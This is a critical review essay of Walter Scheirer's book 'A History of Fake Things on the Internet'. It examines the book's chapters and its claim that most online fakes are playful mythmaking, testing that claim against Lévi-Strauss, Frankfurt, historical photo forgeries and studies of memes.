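# Walter Scheirer's "A History of Fake Things on the Internet" and its central thesis

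## What is the book, and what does it cover?

*A History of Fake Things on the Internet* (2023) is a book by Walter J. Scheirer, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame. Scheirer argues that fake pictures, videos and stories online continue an ancient human habit of making myths, and that most of them are jokes, commentary or self-expression rather than attempts to deceive. He concludes that people have less to fear from these fakes than they commonly think.

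That position is unusual in Scheirer's field, media forensics, the technical study of whether and how someone has altered an image, video or recording. *An Overview of Recent Work in Media Forensics* (2022) lists the questions specialists ask about a suspect picture, including whether someone manipulated it, which part they changed, what tools they used or who they were, and why they did it. The overview leaves aside the last question, which is the main subject of Scheirer's book.

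According to Beasley's profile in *Notre Dame Magazine*, *Having Coffee With . . . Walter Scheirer*, Scheirer began university in international relations and stumbled into computer science through a laboratory job he took for extra money. After a doctorate on artificial intelligence, a start-up and a fellowship at Harvard's Center for Brain Science, he moved to Notre Dame in 2015.

Scheirer told Nautilus that his interest in hackers began in middle school, when a friend showed him some textfiles, plain-text documents in which hackers mixed instructions for getting into computer systems with tales of UFOs and conspiracies. He kept wanting more of them. *Fake or fiction?* (2024), from the Notre Dame Institute for Social Concerns, recounts that he spent his teens around the hacker scene of the 1990s, which he found the best source of information on how the internet worked. He is fond of the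 hackers he writes about, and dedicated the book "to hackers everywhere." He answered "No comment" when the Nautilus interviewer wondered whether he had written an anonymous 2012 textfile that seems to document years of break-ins at companies and government bodies.

### How the book began

In the mid-2010s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research arm, began paying university teams to build software that could spot doctored images and video. Purdue University's *System might detect doctored images and videos for the military* (2016) announced one of these grants, $4.4 million over four years, to a team that included Notre Dame. The concern at first was Photoshop and similar editing software, and later also deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or sound recordings, made or altered with AI, that show people doing or saying what they did not. Scheirer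 writes in *The Strange History—and Even Stranger Future—of Digital Deception*, his short summary of the book, that the first deepfake algorithm went online in 2017.

The researchers needed altered pictures to train and test their software, and the government supplied some. In a passage quoted in Nick Ripatrazone's *Catholic Herald* review of the book, Scheirer describes these as images created specially for the programme to mimic what officials believed was out there. Scheirer wanted real examples, so he sent his students to find them on social media. They found plenty of fakes, but Scheirer writes that these did not fit the government's idea of the problem. There were no deepfakes and hardly any scenes altered realistically enough to fool a viewer. Nearly all the doctored political material consisted of memes.

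A meme, in the definition that Scheirer gives in chapter 1 of *A History of Fake Things on the Internet*, is a piece of culture that people pass from one to another and that changes on the way, much as an organism evolves. Online it is usually a captioned or remixed picture or clip. Scheirer's name for the wider activity is participatory fakery: fake media that ordinary people make and share for amusement, comment or self-expression. DARPA's programme had been set up with an eye to disinformation, which is false material that somebody spreads in order to deceive. (Misinformation is the looser word, and covers falsehoods that people pass on in good faith.)

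This account makes the government look a little more naive than it was. In *Media Forensics*, its description of the programme, DARPA acknowledges that many manipulations are benign and that people make them for fun or as art, and the agency was targeting the rest. The disagreement is therefore about what share of manipulations are benign, and one laboratory's search of social media only begins to settle that.

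It still changed Scheirer's mind about his own profession. He told Beasley that many of the computer scientists he worked with took "fake" to mean "bad", which didn't match the internet he had grown up on. He had half believed their warnings that nobody would be able to trust visual evidence again, but he told the Institute for Social Concerns that as the years passed, he never saw a perfect fake image lead to a crisis. He wrote the book during a 2020–21 fellowship at the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study, among scholars from other disciplines who were working on the nature of trust.

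### Chapters 1 to 5

The book follows four communities: computer hackers, digital artists, media-forensics specialists and AI researchers. Each chapter is roughly a case study of the roots of one technological trend. The chapters are arranged chronologically, but Scheirer says readers can take them in any order without losing much.

Scheirer interviewed the people involved where he could, and he warns that their words will at times "both clarify and beguile." The warning is fair, because much of the hacker history rests on what people remember decades later, and these people were very good at making things up. Case studies also give only limited support to a claim about "most" fakes, since they show how something happened but not how often. In *Disinformation or Shared Search for Meaning?* (Discourse Magazine, 2024), Jacob Bruggeman similarly complains that the approach largely leaves aside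 the big questions about general trends.

Chapter 1, "Restyling Reality", sets out the theory. Drawing on the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, Scheirer proposes that communities have always lived by shared fictions alongside the facts, and that the internet is the newest place for those fictions. He promises to avoid alarmism and to avoid interpreting everything through current American politics.

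Chapter 2, "On the Virtual Frontier of the Imagination", describes how hackers in the early days of the public internet fed the television news programme *Dateline* a tale that the US government was concealing evidence of alien life, and the programme aired it. Part of Scheirer's explanation is that hackers' files typically mixed wild boasts with what looked like real technical output, such as screen captures of someone typing commands into a computer, and readers without expertise couldn't tell which parts to discard. The hacker Chris Goggans, known as Erik Bloodaxe, concluded that outsiders would pay attention to a fake if it looked plausible to non-experts and its message was sensational enough.

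The other part concerns the newsroom. Reporters want scoops with mass appeal, which makes them easier targets than any transmitter or network. Scheirer writes that the news is "in practice, a system that can be hacked." He told IEEE Spectrum that hackers also convinced the *Los Angeles Times* of the false claim that it was possible to break into networks and move satellites in orbit.

In the book, one of the three people who wrote a textfile traces its aliens to the stories of cattle mutilations, UFOs and Bigfoot they had all grown up on in the 1970s. The files were "a stone soup made out of all of this stuff."

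The publisher's *Table of Contents for A History of Fake Things on the Internet*, which includes chapter abstracts, presents the hoax as a counterexample to the assumption that fake news always serves some malicious end. In this account, the hackers were making fun of the news media, and the result was a kind of criticism. That seems right about their motives, but they did intend to deceive the journalists, and the joke depended on it. The case is therefore much stronger evidence that fakery can be playful than that playful fakery isn't deceptive. Scheirer acknowledges that trolls, political operatives and intelligence services later continued what the hackers had started. He also agreed with IEEE Spectrum's interviewer that Goggans's method was an early version of the one behind QAnon, the conspiracy theory that inspired many of the people who stormed the US Capitol in 2021.

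Chapter 3, "Photoshop Fantasies", covers the digital artists and their forerunners, from the invention of the camera to the present. In it, Scheirer argues that people who alter photographs have usually expected viewers to notice the changes.

In chapter 4, "Cheat Codes for Life", Scheirer returns to the hackers and their textfiles. The files circulated on bulletin board systems, which were computers, mostly run by amateurs, that people dialled into by telephone to leave messages and swap documents. The files were plain text because modems were slow and storage was tiny. One board, The Works, opened in New York in 1986 and later moved to Boston. In the early 1990s it advertised more than nine hundred files in ten megabytes of space. Its founder, Jason Scott, supplied the chapter's title. Cheat codes let a video-game player do things that the ordinary game didn't allow, and Scott thought that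 the textfiles did the same for life.

In a 2024 essay for the History News Network, Scheirer describes "Better, Stronger, Faster", a file that the hacker group Cult of the Dead Cow released in 1994. The file deliberately mixes fact and invention. It looks like the record of a break-in at government computers in search of UFO secrets, which was meant to draw newcomers in and get them thinking about how hacking might expose what powerful institutions hide. Scheirer argues that much of this writing began as parody and that its few readers recognised it as such, but that the same sort of material causes trouble when it reaches a global audience who don't know it is a joke. He also admits that some of the longer conspiracy rants read like the work of madmen, and that some of them were.

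The chapter's main story is about a group of hackers who met through The Works and called themselves L0pht Heavy Industries. Literary Hub's *Unlocking Digital Doors*, an extract from the book, describes how they testified to the US Congress that they could take down the internet in thirty minutes. Politicians and reporters believed them. Other hackers were less sure, and some went looking for the attack and found several new ones, but not L0pht's. L0pht's attack exploited a real bug in the border gateway protocol, the system by which large networks pass traffic between one another. But L0pht had already told the vendors about the bug, and the fixes were in place by the time the group testified, so the threat was mostly for show. It did not hurt the hackers' careers. Two of them went on to found a software-auditing firm that later sold for $614 million, and another worked for DARPA and Google.

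The chapter also covers less good-humoured fakes. As hackers' files grew more technical around 2000, invented security flaws began to circulate alongside real ones. Scheirer calls this technical disinformation. Some hackers compiled lists that named and shamed people who spread bogus material. Others, among the most skilled, planted fakes to discredit rivals who they believed had broken the scene's unwritten rules. These planted fakes were clearly disinformation, and they came from within the community Scheirer most admires.

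Chapter 5, "Speculative Sleuths", is about Scheirer's own colleagues in forensics, and it is the most uncomfortable chapter for them. The basic tools of digital image editing came out of the creative arts. But some of the more advanced algorithms that followed were designed to hide evidence of tampering, and forensics researchers invented most of them. They had an ordinary reason to do this work, since a detector exposed only to careless fakes may fail on a careful one. Scheirer still finds it ironic that the people charged with protecting the integrity of images did so much to undermine it. Image editing and forensics were close from the start. Edward Delp, who spoke for the DARPA-funded team at Purdue in 2016, had earlier been academic adviser to Thomas Knoll, who left his doctorate to market what became Photoshop.

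In her netwars review, *A History of Fake Things on the Internet* (2024), Wendy Grossman takes Scheirer to be describing an arms race between fakers and detectors. In chapter 5, the same people are often on both sides. Scheirer adds that forensics specialists frequently relied on myths of their own to raise the alarm about image manipulation, which would make the fear of fakes partly storytelling too. This deserves some weight because he is an insider, but it doesn't show that the alarm was false. A propagandist can use a technique for hiding tampering just as well as the professor who published it. Scheirer still sees a role for forensic analysis in rooting out harmful material, as long as nobody sensationalises it.

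### Chapter 6, and the complaint that the book wanders

Chapter 6, "Virtualized Horror", covers shock sites, which are web pages that exist to display gruesome or obscene pictures. The main example is rotten.com, created in 1996 by Tom Dell, a programmer at the browser company Netscape who used the hacker name "Soylent". Bruggeman explains that many hackers saw sharing such pictures as a political act, a way to insist that the internet should not be censored. Scheirer interviewed people who had watched the scene develop, and collected new material on the message board 4chan and on early business plans for social media. He partly defends the content, writing that horrifying pictures can teach an attentive viewer something and can be culturally significant as well as disturbing.

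In *Internet Imagination Running Amok*, a review for the Bulwark, Dent (2024) says this chapter has "nothing to do with internet fakery" and that the book as a whole is more a history of the early internet than of falsehoods. Becca Rothfeld, in The Washington Post's *Online hoaxes may matter less than we fear*, found all the stories and theories entertaining, but only some of them obviously relevant to online fakes.

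In chapter 1, Scheirer says he chose each trend as an example of how myths become tied to new means of communication. Shock sites fit that criterion because hackers built them, their users told stories through them, and some of what they showed was staged. The abstract of the chapter on shock content also places much of it "within the realm of myth".

This makes the book consistent but weakens its argument about fakes. A genuine photograph of a corpse is not a fake, whatever stories people tell about it. If "myth" includes that photograph, then showing that something online is a myth doesn't tell us anything about fakes in particular, and the chapter can't count as evidence that most fakes are harmless or playful. Dent's objection mostly stands, and the chapter is better read as part of a history of hacker culture, which makes up much of the book.

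### Chapters 7 and 8, and the paperback

Chapter 7, "Dreams of a Clairvoyant AI", covers AI researchers and the generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that engineers train against each other. One produces images, the other scores images as real or generated, and training continues until the scorer can no longer tell the two apart. The results looked so convincing that some computer scientists made what Scheirer calls "astonishing claims" about these systems' power to predict the far-off future. He asks whether anyone should believe such pictures, or whether they are "myths from a synthetic imagination".

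The training procedure suggests an answer. It rewards an image for looking like the photographs in the training set, and it never compares a picture of the future with the future itself, so the result is a plausible illustration. The chapter supports the thesis with a case in which the myth-makers are scientists, who need not have meant to deceive anyone and may have believed the images their machine produced.

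Chapter 8, "Creative Spaces", brings the story to the present and ends optimistically. Scheirer thinks most people are using these tools to communicate, collaborate and create.

A paperback of *A History of Fake Things on the Internet* followed in December 2025, probably without updates to the text. An Australian bookseller labels it a "New edition", but the publisher's page mentions no revision and gives the same length, 264 pages, for the hardback and paperback. The distributor Woodslane lists the paperback at 277 pages, but with the same eight chapter titles. The AI in the book is therefore the AI of the early 2020s. In chapter 1, Scheirer's example of a program that can write comprehensible passages of text is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

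## Why does Scheirer call online fakery mythmaking?

Scheirer thinks people who make and share fakes online are mostly doing what the ancient Greeks did with Homer. They retell stories everyone knows, change them, and use them to make sense of their own lives. He argues for this in chapter 1, building on Lévi-Strauss. Some of his optimism comes from Bruno Maçães, a Portuguese political scientist whose *History Has Begun* argues that people should embrace the internet's mythmaking instead of fearing it. Scheirer likes the vision but finds Maçães "meager with the evidence", and sets out to supply it himself.

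### The argument in five steps

Scheirer doesn't number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People run into contradictions that they can't think their way out of. A myth simplifies the contradiction so that the mind can deal with it, which may relieve anxiety or open up new possibilities for a society.
2. Everyone in a community draws on the same myths, so people live in two timelines at once. One is the historical timeline of the physical world, and the other is the myth cycle, a fictional timeline that the community shares.
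3. Each new medium carries the myth cycle onward. Scheirer follows it from recited poems through painted pots, histories and novels to printed pamphlets.
4. Audiences consumed print, radio and television passively. On the internet information flows both ways, and cheap software lets ordinary people rework a story and send it out again.
5. A great deal of fake material online is therefore what anyone should expect. If the urge to tell meaningful stories explains it, the situation is "ultimately good".

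The "if" is Scheirer's own, and it matters because he hasn't yet shown that storytelling is the explanation. He also warns on the chapter's first page that "myriad dangers" lurk online. Even if storytelling does explain the abundance of fakes, to call it good he also needs the premise that the stories people want to tell each other do more good than harm. The first four steps don't establish this, since people can find a story deeply meaningful and still be worse off for believing it.

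### What Lévi-Strauss wrote

Scheirer quotes at length from Lévi-Strauss's essay *The Structural Study of Myth* (1955), which gives good support to the idea that myths deal with contradictions. Lévi-Strauss asks why myths from distant parts of the world look remarkably alike when anything can happen in a myth. He argues that a myth's meaning lies in how its elements combine, much as a word's meaning lies in a combination of sounds. To find the combinations, he breaks a story into short sentences, writes each on an index card, and sorts the cards into columns of events that have something in common.

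Claude Lévi-Strauss sorts the elements of the Oedipus myth into four columns. In the first, people are too close to their relatives, as when Oedipus marries his mother. In the second, they are not close enough, as when he kills his father. The third column has men overcoming monsters associated with the earth. The fourth has names that hint at trouble with walking, such as Oedipus, which means "swollen foot". In many mythologies, people who have just emerged from the ground walk badly.

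Lévi-Strauss concludes that the Oedipus myth is about a conflict between an old belief that humans grew out of the earth and the knowledge that they have two parents. The story never resolves this conflict, but pairs it with one from family life, between overvaluing relatives and undervaluing them. These are opposed in the same way as trying to escape an origin in the earth and failing to escape it. This similarity makes the old belief seem true.

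For Lévi-Strauss, a myth offers "a logical model capable of overcoming a contradiction", though he adds in brackets that this is impossible if the contradiction is real. Scheirer omits this qualification and writes that the simplification is often a breakthrough. On Lévi-Strauss's account, people may feel that a myth has helped them understand a problem when they have only replaced it with a more comfortable one.

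The relief from anxiety isn't in the essay either. In it, Lévi-Strauss criticizes scholars who reduce myths to vague emotions. Scheirer also describes myth as the product of a "collective unconscious", Carl Jung's idea, and cites the mythologist Joseph Campbell. Lévi-Strauss rejected Jung's archetypes, patterns supposed to carry the same meaning wherever they appear. He compared belief in them to the old mistake of thinking that a word's sound naturally fits its meaning.

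The two timelines are harder to trace. The closest match in the 1955 essay is the observation that a myth is set long ago but describes a pattern that still holds. That observation is about time inside a myth, not about people living in two timelines. The passage Scheirer quotes after introducing the timelines concerns a different claim, that mythical thought is as rigorous as science. He also cites later works by Lévi-Strauss and may have found the timelines there.

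Lévi-Strauss also argues in the essay that politics has largely replaced myth in modern societies. He writes that to a French politician, the Revolution is both a series of past events and a pattern for reading the present. If he is right, politics is the first place to look for modern myths, which is awkward for Scheirer, who puts political material aside at the start. More helpfully for Scheirer, Lévi-Strauss says that a myth consists of all its versions, with no true original, so even Freud's use of Oedipus counts as one more version. That describes a meme very well, and Scheirer could have made more of it.

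### Greek pots and internet memes

Scheirer's main evidence for continuity is a set of pictures in which he places painted pots from ancient Athens next to memes.

| Device | Greek pot | Internet meme |
|---|---|---|
| A stock character in a hero's place | A satyr as Heracles, 460 BCE | Wojak, a melancholy cartoon man, as Captain America |
| An animal dressed for war | An owl as the goddess Athena, about 410–390 BCE | Doge, a Shiba Inu dog, as Darth Vader |
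| An exaggerated body | A caricature of a bystander, 460–440 BCE | The "big brain", used to mock bad decisions |
| Baffling text | Two Amazons and a dog with unreadable words, 525–510 BCE | "Meme Man", used to mock Wall Street |

Greeks knew the story of Heracles going to the Garden of the Hesperides. The painter of this jug kept the scene but gave the hero's part to a satyr, a stock figure of wild behaviour. Anyone who knew the story would notice the swap and see that the painter was making fun of heroic valour. Whoever put Wojak in Captain America's costume did the same thing to a Marvel hero. Viewers need to know the original to get either joke, and those who know it wouldn't be deceived.

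The pots also travelled. Athenians made hundreds of thousands of them in the sixth and fifth centuries BCE, and passing on a jug was far easier than reciting a long poem from memory. Painters mixed their stock characters with real athletic contests and festivals, which let them comment on current affairs.

Scheirer told IEEE Spectrum that with older media you had to be an artist to tell the story, while anybody could receive it. He made the same point about stained-glass windows, where craftsmen reworked the same saints from church to church. A pot painter was therefore closer to a newspaper cartoonist than to someone posting on social media. Painted pots are evidence that remixing is old, but not that ordinary people did it.

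The baffling text on the pot is a weaker match for an absurd meme than it looks. Scheirer suggests that nonsense writing on pots could work as absurd humour, though he also mentions misspelling and decoration as possible explanations. He cites *Making Sense of Nonsense Inscriptions Associated with Amazons and Scythians* (2014), in which Mayor, Colarusso and Saunders ask whether some of these inscriptions are foreign words in Greek letters. One of the twelve vases they study is the pot Scheirer shows. They read the word near the dog as an ancient form of Abkhazian, a language of the Caucasus, meaning roughly "set the dog loose". The study is preliminary, and one letter in the word is uncertain, but if they are right, the painter wrote a caption that resembles an absurd meme only to viewers who can't read it.

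In his Discourse Magazine review, Bruggeman writes that historians might raise the same objection to Scheirer that some raised to Lévi-Strauss, that a universal pattern can obscure the differences between societies and technologies. He doubts, for instance, Scheirer's suggestion that a photographer of the 1840s would have been "right at home on 4chan". He still finds Scheirer's long view of history alluring.

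The objection seems right, and Lévi-Strauss made a related one himself. He blamed the poor results of comparative mythology partly on scholars who picked the versions they preferred. He wanted every known version of a myth recorded on cards, and expected that comparing them properly would take IBM equipment. Scheirer compares only four pots with four memes. He had hundreds of thousands of vases to choose from, so a good match for a meme shows that such pots existed, but not that they were typical.

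If people have always made myths, that helps to explain why there are fakes on the internet at all, but not why there are so many or whether they affect people as painted jugs did. Scheirer has to explain the quantity by pointing to smartphones, cheap software and billions of users, all of which are new.

### Lies, bullshit and myths

According to The Yale Review's *Myth and Anarchy*, most people use "myth" to mean either an untouchable truth from the deep past or a pervasive falsehood. Scheirer draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt to distinguish myths from lies and bullshit. A lie is an attempt to deceive someone for a specific, limited purpose. Bullshit is largely empty talk from someone who doesn't care about the truth. A myth has real content and a much larger aim, because it expresses a whole community and builds connections between its members.

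Scheirer argues that memes aren't lies, because they are too creative and usually have no immediate, limited objective. He says they aren't bullshit either, because they carry more information.

Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (2005) supports Scheirer less than he suggests. Frankfurt writes that a lie has a "sharp focus" because the liar wants to plant one falsehood in one place. The bullshitter's focus, by contrast, is "panoramic rather than particular", and he has more room for "improvisation, color, and imaginative play". Creativity and the lack of a narrow target are thus typical of bullshit, so Scheirer can't use them to argue that memes aren't lies without making memes look more like bullshit.

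Scheirer's point about information has some basis, because Frankfurt compares bullshit to hot air. But Frankfurt's test is whether the speaker cares how things really are. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, call indifference to truth and falsity "alethic indifference". Frankfurt's classic examples come from advertising, public relations and politics, where skilled people labour over every word and image. A clever, detailed meme would count as bullshit if its maker presented it as true without caring whether it was. Frankfurt considers bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lying.

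The same essay contains a better defence of memes. In what Frankfurt calls a bull session, friends try out opinions on religion, politics or sex to hear how they sound. Everyone understands that nobody is committed to what they say, so nobody is pretending, and it isn't bullshit. A group chat full of doctored pictures can work the same way. But this defence depends on everybody in the conversation knowing the rules, and people can easily share a picture outside the conversation it was made for.

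In his pamphlet *A Modest Proposal* (1729), Jonathan Swift attacked the neglect of Ireland's poor by suggesting that they sell their children to the rich as food. Scheirer writes that the pamphlet has set off moral panics ever since, and that each one makes the joke funnier to those who understand it. He told Nautilus that public readings still upset people today. He adds that much of the internet is like this, and that social media feeds encourage people to stop at the surface meaning.

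Scheirer treats the pamphlet as a prank in the sense used by Kembrew McLeod, a communication professor at the University of Iowa. McLeod's formula is "performance art + satire × media". The performance provokes a reaction, the satire gives people something to think about, and the medium, which for Swift was the printing press, multiplies the effect.

A medium also multiplies misreadings. Misreadings of Swift's "A Modest Proposal" did relatively little harm, because people who missed the joke were horrified and nobody acted on the proposal. Satire does more harm when people miss the joke and like what they think they have read.

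### Can a myth be false and harmful?

QAnon is the obvious test of Scheirer's claim that online fakery is mythmaking. In chapter 1 he lists it as one of several "madcap meme movements", along with the amateur stock traders of WallStreetBets and the joke cryptocurrency Dogecoin, and he finds their success unsurprising if myth has returned online. QAnon fits his definition of a myth very well. It has plenty of content, its followers developed the story together, and it gives them a grand account of the world and each other's company. It is also false, and some of its believers stormed the US Capitol.

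Scheirer's definition sorts fakes by their form and aim, not by whether they are true or safe, so a dangerous falsehood can count as a myth. A story can also be both a lie and a myth, as was the alien story that hackers fed to *Dateline*, because a lie depends on what the teller intended and a myth on what a community does with the story.

Scheirer also uses ancient examples. He notes that many people believed in the Trojan War although nobody has definitive proof that it took place. Herodotus reported that ants bigger than foxes dug up gold in the Persian desert, and Pliny the Elder repeated the story as fact hundreds of years later. Scheirer argues that Greek audiences expected historians to blend events with myth because the blend conveyed more of the culture. That may be true, but Romans who read Pliny's *Natural History* to learn about ants were still misinformed.

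According to EBSCO's reference article on Lévi-Strauss, the logic of myth "works for both good and ill". The article's example is the habit of sorting the world into opposites, which starts innocently with day and night but can soon lead to sexism and racism.

Scheirer seems to accept something like this, since he advises looking at a fake's message to tell whether it poses a threat. That is sensible advice, but it means that calling a fake a "myth" isn't enough to show whether it is dangerous. Somebody still has to judge each message, and as Bruggeman points out, any such judgement will be controversial.

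### McLuhan, television and AI

Scheirer also offers an explanation for why myth came back when it did. For centuries the clergy and aristocracy guarded the myth cycles. After the Thirty Years' War, a rising middle class pushed the supernatural aside in favour of rational markets. After the Second World War, national television and a few giant companies gave everyone in a country much the same culture. Then networked computers exposed people to ideas from around the world, and they split into what Scheirer calls "myth-driven tribes".

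The last part comes from the technology investor Paul Graham, who calls it refragmentation. Scheirer also cites the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who holds that a life of constant striving for the market makes people ill and counts even schizophrenia among the symptoms. Scheirer admits that this is controversial, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

Refragmentation creates a problem for the comparison with Greece. On Scheirer's account, a myth cycle works because everyone in a community shares a frame of reference, as Homer's audience did. The internet puts a vast number of communities with different frames on one network, so their stories keep reaching people who don't know the original. This division lets people live by their own group's stories, but it also makes other groups' stories hard to understand. Scheirer acknowledges that Graham proposed refragmentation to explain political polarisation.

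The hero of Scheirer's account of technology is Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist who coined "the medium is the message". In the 1960s McLuhan imagined a network that would extend the human nervous system and carry the projections of everyone's imagination. Scheirer contrasts this with the "information superhighway" that large corporations promoted in the 1990s, a sort of global database for facts and commerce. He thinks people got McLuhan's network but still expect the superhighway, so they mistake invented material for a fault in the system.

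This is persuasive as a description of how people use the internet, but less so as a history of who built it. In his summary of the book, Scheirer writes that computer hackers built the internet's infrastructure on McLuhan's thinking. Living Internet, an online history, credits other people. J.C.R. Licklider, the head of a military research office, championed a nationwide network. Lawrence Roberts led the development of the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, which went live in October 1969. It relied on packet switching, a way of sending data in small blocks, which Paul Baran invented in the United States and Donald Davies invented a few years later in Britain. The site's index lists McLuhan as someone who "foresees" the global village.

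McLuhan may still have influenced the engineers. Ripatrazone recalls that by the end of the 1960s McLuhan was on magazine covers and prime-time television, so they had probably heard of him. But supporting Scheirer's claim would require evidence that particular engineers designed something differently because of an idea they took from McLuhan. In chapter 1 Scheirer makes the safer claim that mid-century media theorists largely predicted what would happen online. That is enough for his argument, since the engineers' intentions wouldn't settle whether today's fakes are good for anyone. McLuhan was also less cheerful than this role suggests. Ripatrazone writes that he feared what would become of people as they moved into an electronic, bodiless existence.

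AI is the newest technology to sustain the myth cycle. People post altered pictures and invented stories, companies train AI systems on them, and the systems produce new material that goes back online. Scheirer finds this process "uncannily similar" to Lévi-Strauss's myth cycle. He writes that each improvement "pushes us further into a hallucinatory realm", and he told Nautilus that the internet, especially with AI tools, is like a dreamscape.

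The similarity is only partial, because Scheirer defines a myth as the collective expression of a community, and a picture that one person generates with a machine and nobody passes on doesn't express a community. It could become part of a myth if other people adopted and reworked it. But in the same chapter Scheirer reports estimates that people generate less than 60 per cent of web traffic and that bots make up the bulk of users on various social media platforms. If those estimates are roughly right, some of what looks like a community sharing stories is bots posting to other bots.

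## Are most online fakes playful and not meant to deceive?

Most online fakes are probably not meant to be mistaken for the real thing, though nobody has counted them. Calling them playful is a stronger claim, because many openly altered pictures are threats, advertisements or propaganda.

The answer also depends on what counts as a fake. In chapter 1, Scheirer writes that nearly all the images and videos people share on social media have been altered in some way, including by phones that automatically and without notice improve their owners' appearance. By that definition, hardly any fakes are lies, so the claim is true but uninteresting. It becomes interesting when it covers only things that somebody deliberately changed or invented. In the same chapter, he writes that it is "currently unknown" how much of the internet is fake.

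### Altered photographs before the internet

Scheirer's evidence starts in 1840, when Hippolyte Bayard photographed himself posing as a drowned man. The picture was both a joke and a complaint, because Bayard had invented a photographic process and felt that the French government had favoured his rival, Louis Daguerre. Slides from a course at UC Santa Barbara (2025) quote his caption, which begins, "The corpse which you see here is that of M. Bayard".

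Commercial photographers soon offered alterations as a service. Scheirer writes that people sitting for a portrait could order effects from a catalogue, and studios routinely removed freckles and blemishes. Comic postcards went further. The Washington Post describes one from the book, an advertisement for Wisconsin in which men cut corn cobs the size of logs with a saw. The postcard fooled nobody. A retouched portrait was a little less innocent, because a distant suitor who received the print might not know, as the sitter did, that freckles had been removed.

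More boldly, Scheirer thinks, judging by the surviving examples, that people who altered political photographs more often than not wanted viewers to notice. Soviet group portraits had large gaps where purged officials had stood, which served as a warning to everyone else to obey. Enver Hoxha, the communist ruler of Albania, had two of his old classmates erased from a photograph, but their shoes remained.

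This reading fits some of the pictures better than others. Nikolai Yezhov ran Stalin's secret police during the Great Purge and was executed in 1940. A retoucher later removed him from a photograph of him with Stalin beside the Moscow-Volga Canal. NewseumED's *Photographic Lies in Stalin's Russia* points out that canal water took his place, so there was no gap to notice. People who remembered Yezhov may have understood the message, but a child who saw only the later version would have seen Stalin by a canal. The historian Jessica Werneke told National Geographic that such erasures were "a means of rewriting history". She also says that retouchers commonly hid Stalin's smallpox scars, which only worked if viewers didn't notice. Even where Scheirer is right about the gaps, the pictures were threats, so they were hardly playful.

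Other fakers plainly wanted people to believe them. Spirit photographers exposed the same negative twice so that a dead relative seemed to hover near the sitter. Scheirer told Nautilus that people now do much the same with deepfakes of the dead because they want to keep in touch with them. That wish explains why customers wanted the pictures, but a photographer who sold a double exposure as a ghost was still deceiving them.

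Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023) gives more examples. In the 1870s, Eugène Appert made a photo series on alleged atrocities by the Paris Commune, the radical government that briefly ran the city in 1871. He posed actors, pasted on the heads of real people and painted in smoke and blood. Much of the French public seems to have believed him. The *New York Evening Graphic* used similar methods to illustrate scandals in the 1920s and 1930s, and presented its composites as genuine. More respectable papers also altered their pictures. The engraver Stephen Horgan wrote in 1884 that newspapers changed every photograph to some degree before printing it, because few had enough "spirit" as they were.

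Digital tools served the same purpose. The Nation (2025) describes a Photoshopped picture from the 2004 US election that seemed to show that John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, had radical roots.

A fake that begins as fun can still deceive people. An essay on Bunk recounts how teenagers' pictures of fairies fooled Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, who published a book about them in 1922.

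The known fakes are also a biased sample, because people know that a picture is fake only if somebody noticed, confessed or kept the original. Fakes that fooled everybody are still in the archives as genuine photographs. The known examples therefore lean towards fakes that were easy to spot, and nobody can say by how much. This history supports little more than the modest version of the claim in Notre Dame's summary of Scheirer's *Photoshop Fantasies* (a piece with the same title as chapter 3), which is that people have "sometimes" manipulated photographs for creative expression.

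### What the students' search can support

Scheirer's students searched social media and found mostly memes. Their search is closer to a measurement, because they looked for whatever was there. But in the book, Scheirer reports the result only in phrases such as "very few" and "nearly all". There doesn't seem to be a published record of how many images the students collected, which sites the images came from, or how the students decided that a picture was realistic enough to deceive.

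The search still deserves some weight, because the forensics researchers who ran it needed realistic forgeries to test their software. If such forgeries had been common on the sites they searched, they should have found more.

But they could only collect fakes they recognised as fakes, and a good forgery is hard to recognise, which was why the government was paying for detection software. So the search was bound to turn up more memes than forgeries, even if both had been equally common.

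People can use memes to joke or to lie, so finding that nearly all altered political pictures are memes doesn't show how many are meant to mislead. In his summary of the book, Scheirer himself writes that some memes are innocent jokes and others are "deceitful and laced with violent rhetoric".

### Two million pictures from Indonesia

For the study *Automatic Discovery of Meme Genres with Diverse Appearances* (Theisen, Brogan and colleagues, 2020), Scheirer's group collected 174,328 images from Twitter and 1,851,411 from Instagram that related to Indonesia's 2019 election.

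The researchers wanted software that could find genres of memes without a person looking at every picture. This is hard because two memes of the same genre can look quite different, for example when thousands of people photograph themselves making the same gesture. The software picks out small visual details in each image, searches for other images with matching details, and groups them. It produced 7,691 clusters, and the researchers also described five broader "super-genres".

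In one genre, voters showed the finger they had dipped in ink at the polling station. Other clusters were advertisements, and one contained pictures of vote tallies linked to fraud allegations.

According to Lab Manager's *An Early Warning System to Fight Disinformation Online*, the team found both spontaneous and coordinated campaigns to influence the election and incite violence. Protests after the result left eight people dead and hundreds injured, although that doesn't show that the images caused them.

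These two million images can't provide the count missing from the students' search. The researchers chose their sources with the help of fact-checkers, who know where to find misleading material, so the collection probably contains a disproportionate amount of it. The software grouped the images by appearance, and nobody sorted them by whether their makers intended to deceive.

Many of the pictures weren't fakes. A photograph of an inky finger, for example, is usually genuine. A real picture of a vote tally can accompany either an honest report or an invented story about fraud, and software that compares only the pictures can't distinguish between the two.

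### Do obvious fakes work better than perfect ones?

Scheirer also thinks realistic deceptions should be rare because they don't work. He borrows from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought nobody could plausibly rewrite history because the truth is "what we cannot change". Once many people have witnessed an event, recorded it and talked about it, a forger has little chance of persuading them that it happened differently. Someone who makes an obvious change doesn't have this problem, and Scheirer thinks people who already sympathise with the message also respond better to obvious changes.

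His main example is a deepfake from March 2022, soon after Russia's invasion, in which the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, seemed to ask his troops to stand down. Scheirer explains that the troops kept fighting because too many people in the war had connections to Zelensky's government and knew he hadn't said it.

This is weak evidence about perfect fakes, because the video was far from perfect. The New Atlantis calls it "cartoonish" and reports that people debunked it within minutes, and the Cardiff University essay doubts that anyone meant it seriously. Zelensky was also one of the most closely watched people in the world at the time. Scheirer's explanation wouldn't apply to a convincing fake recording of a local official's private conversation, because hardly anyone would know firsthand that the conversation never took place.

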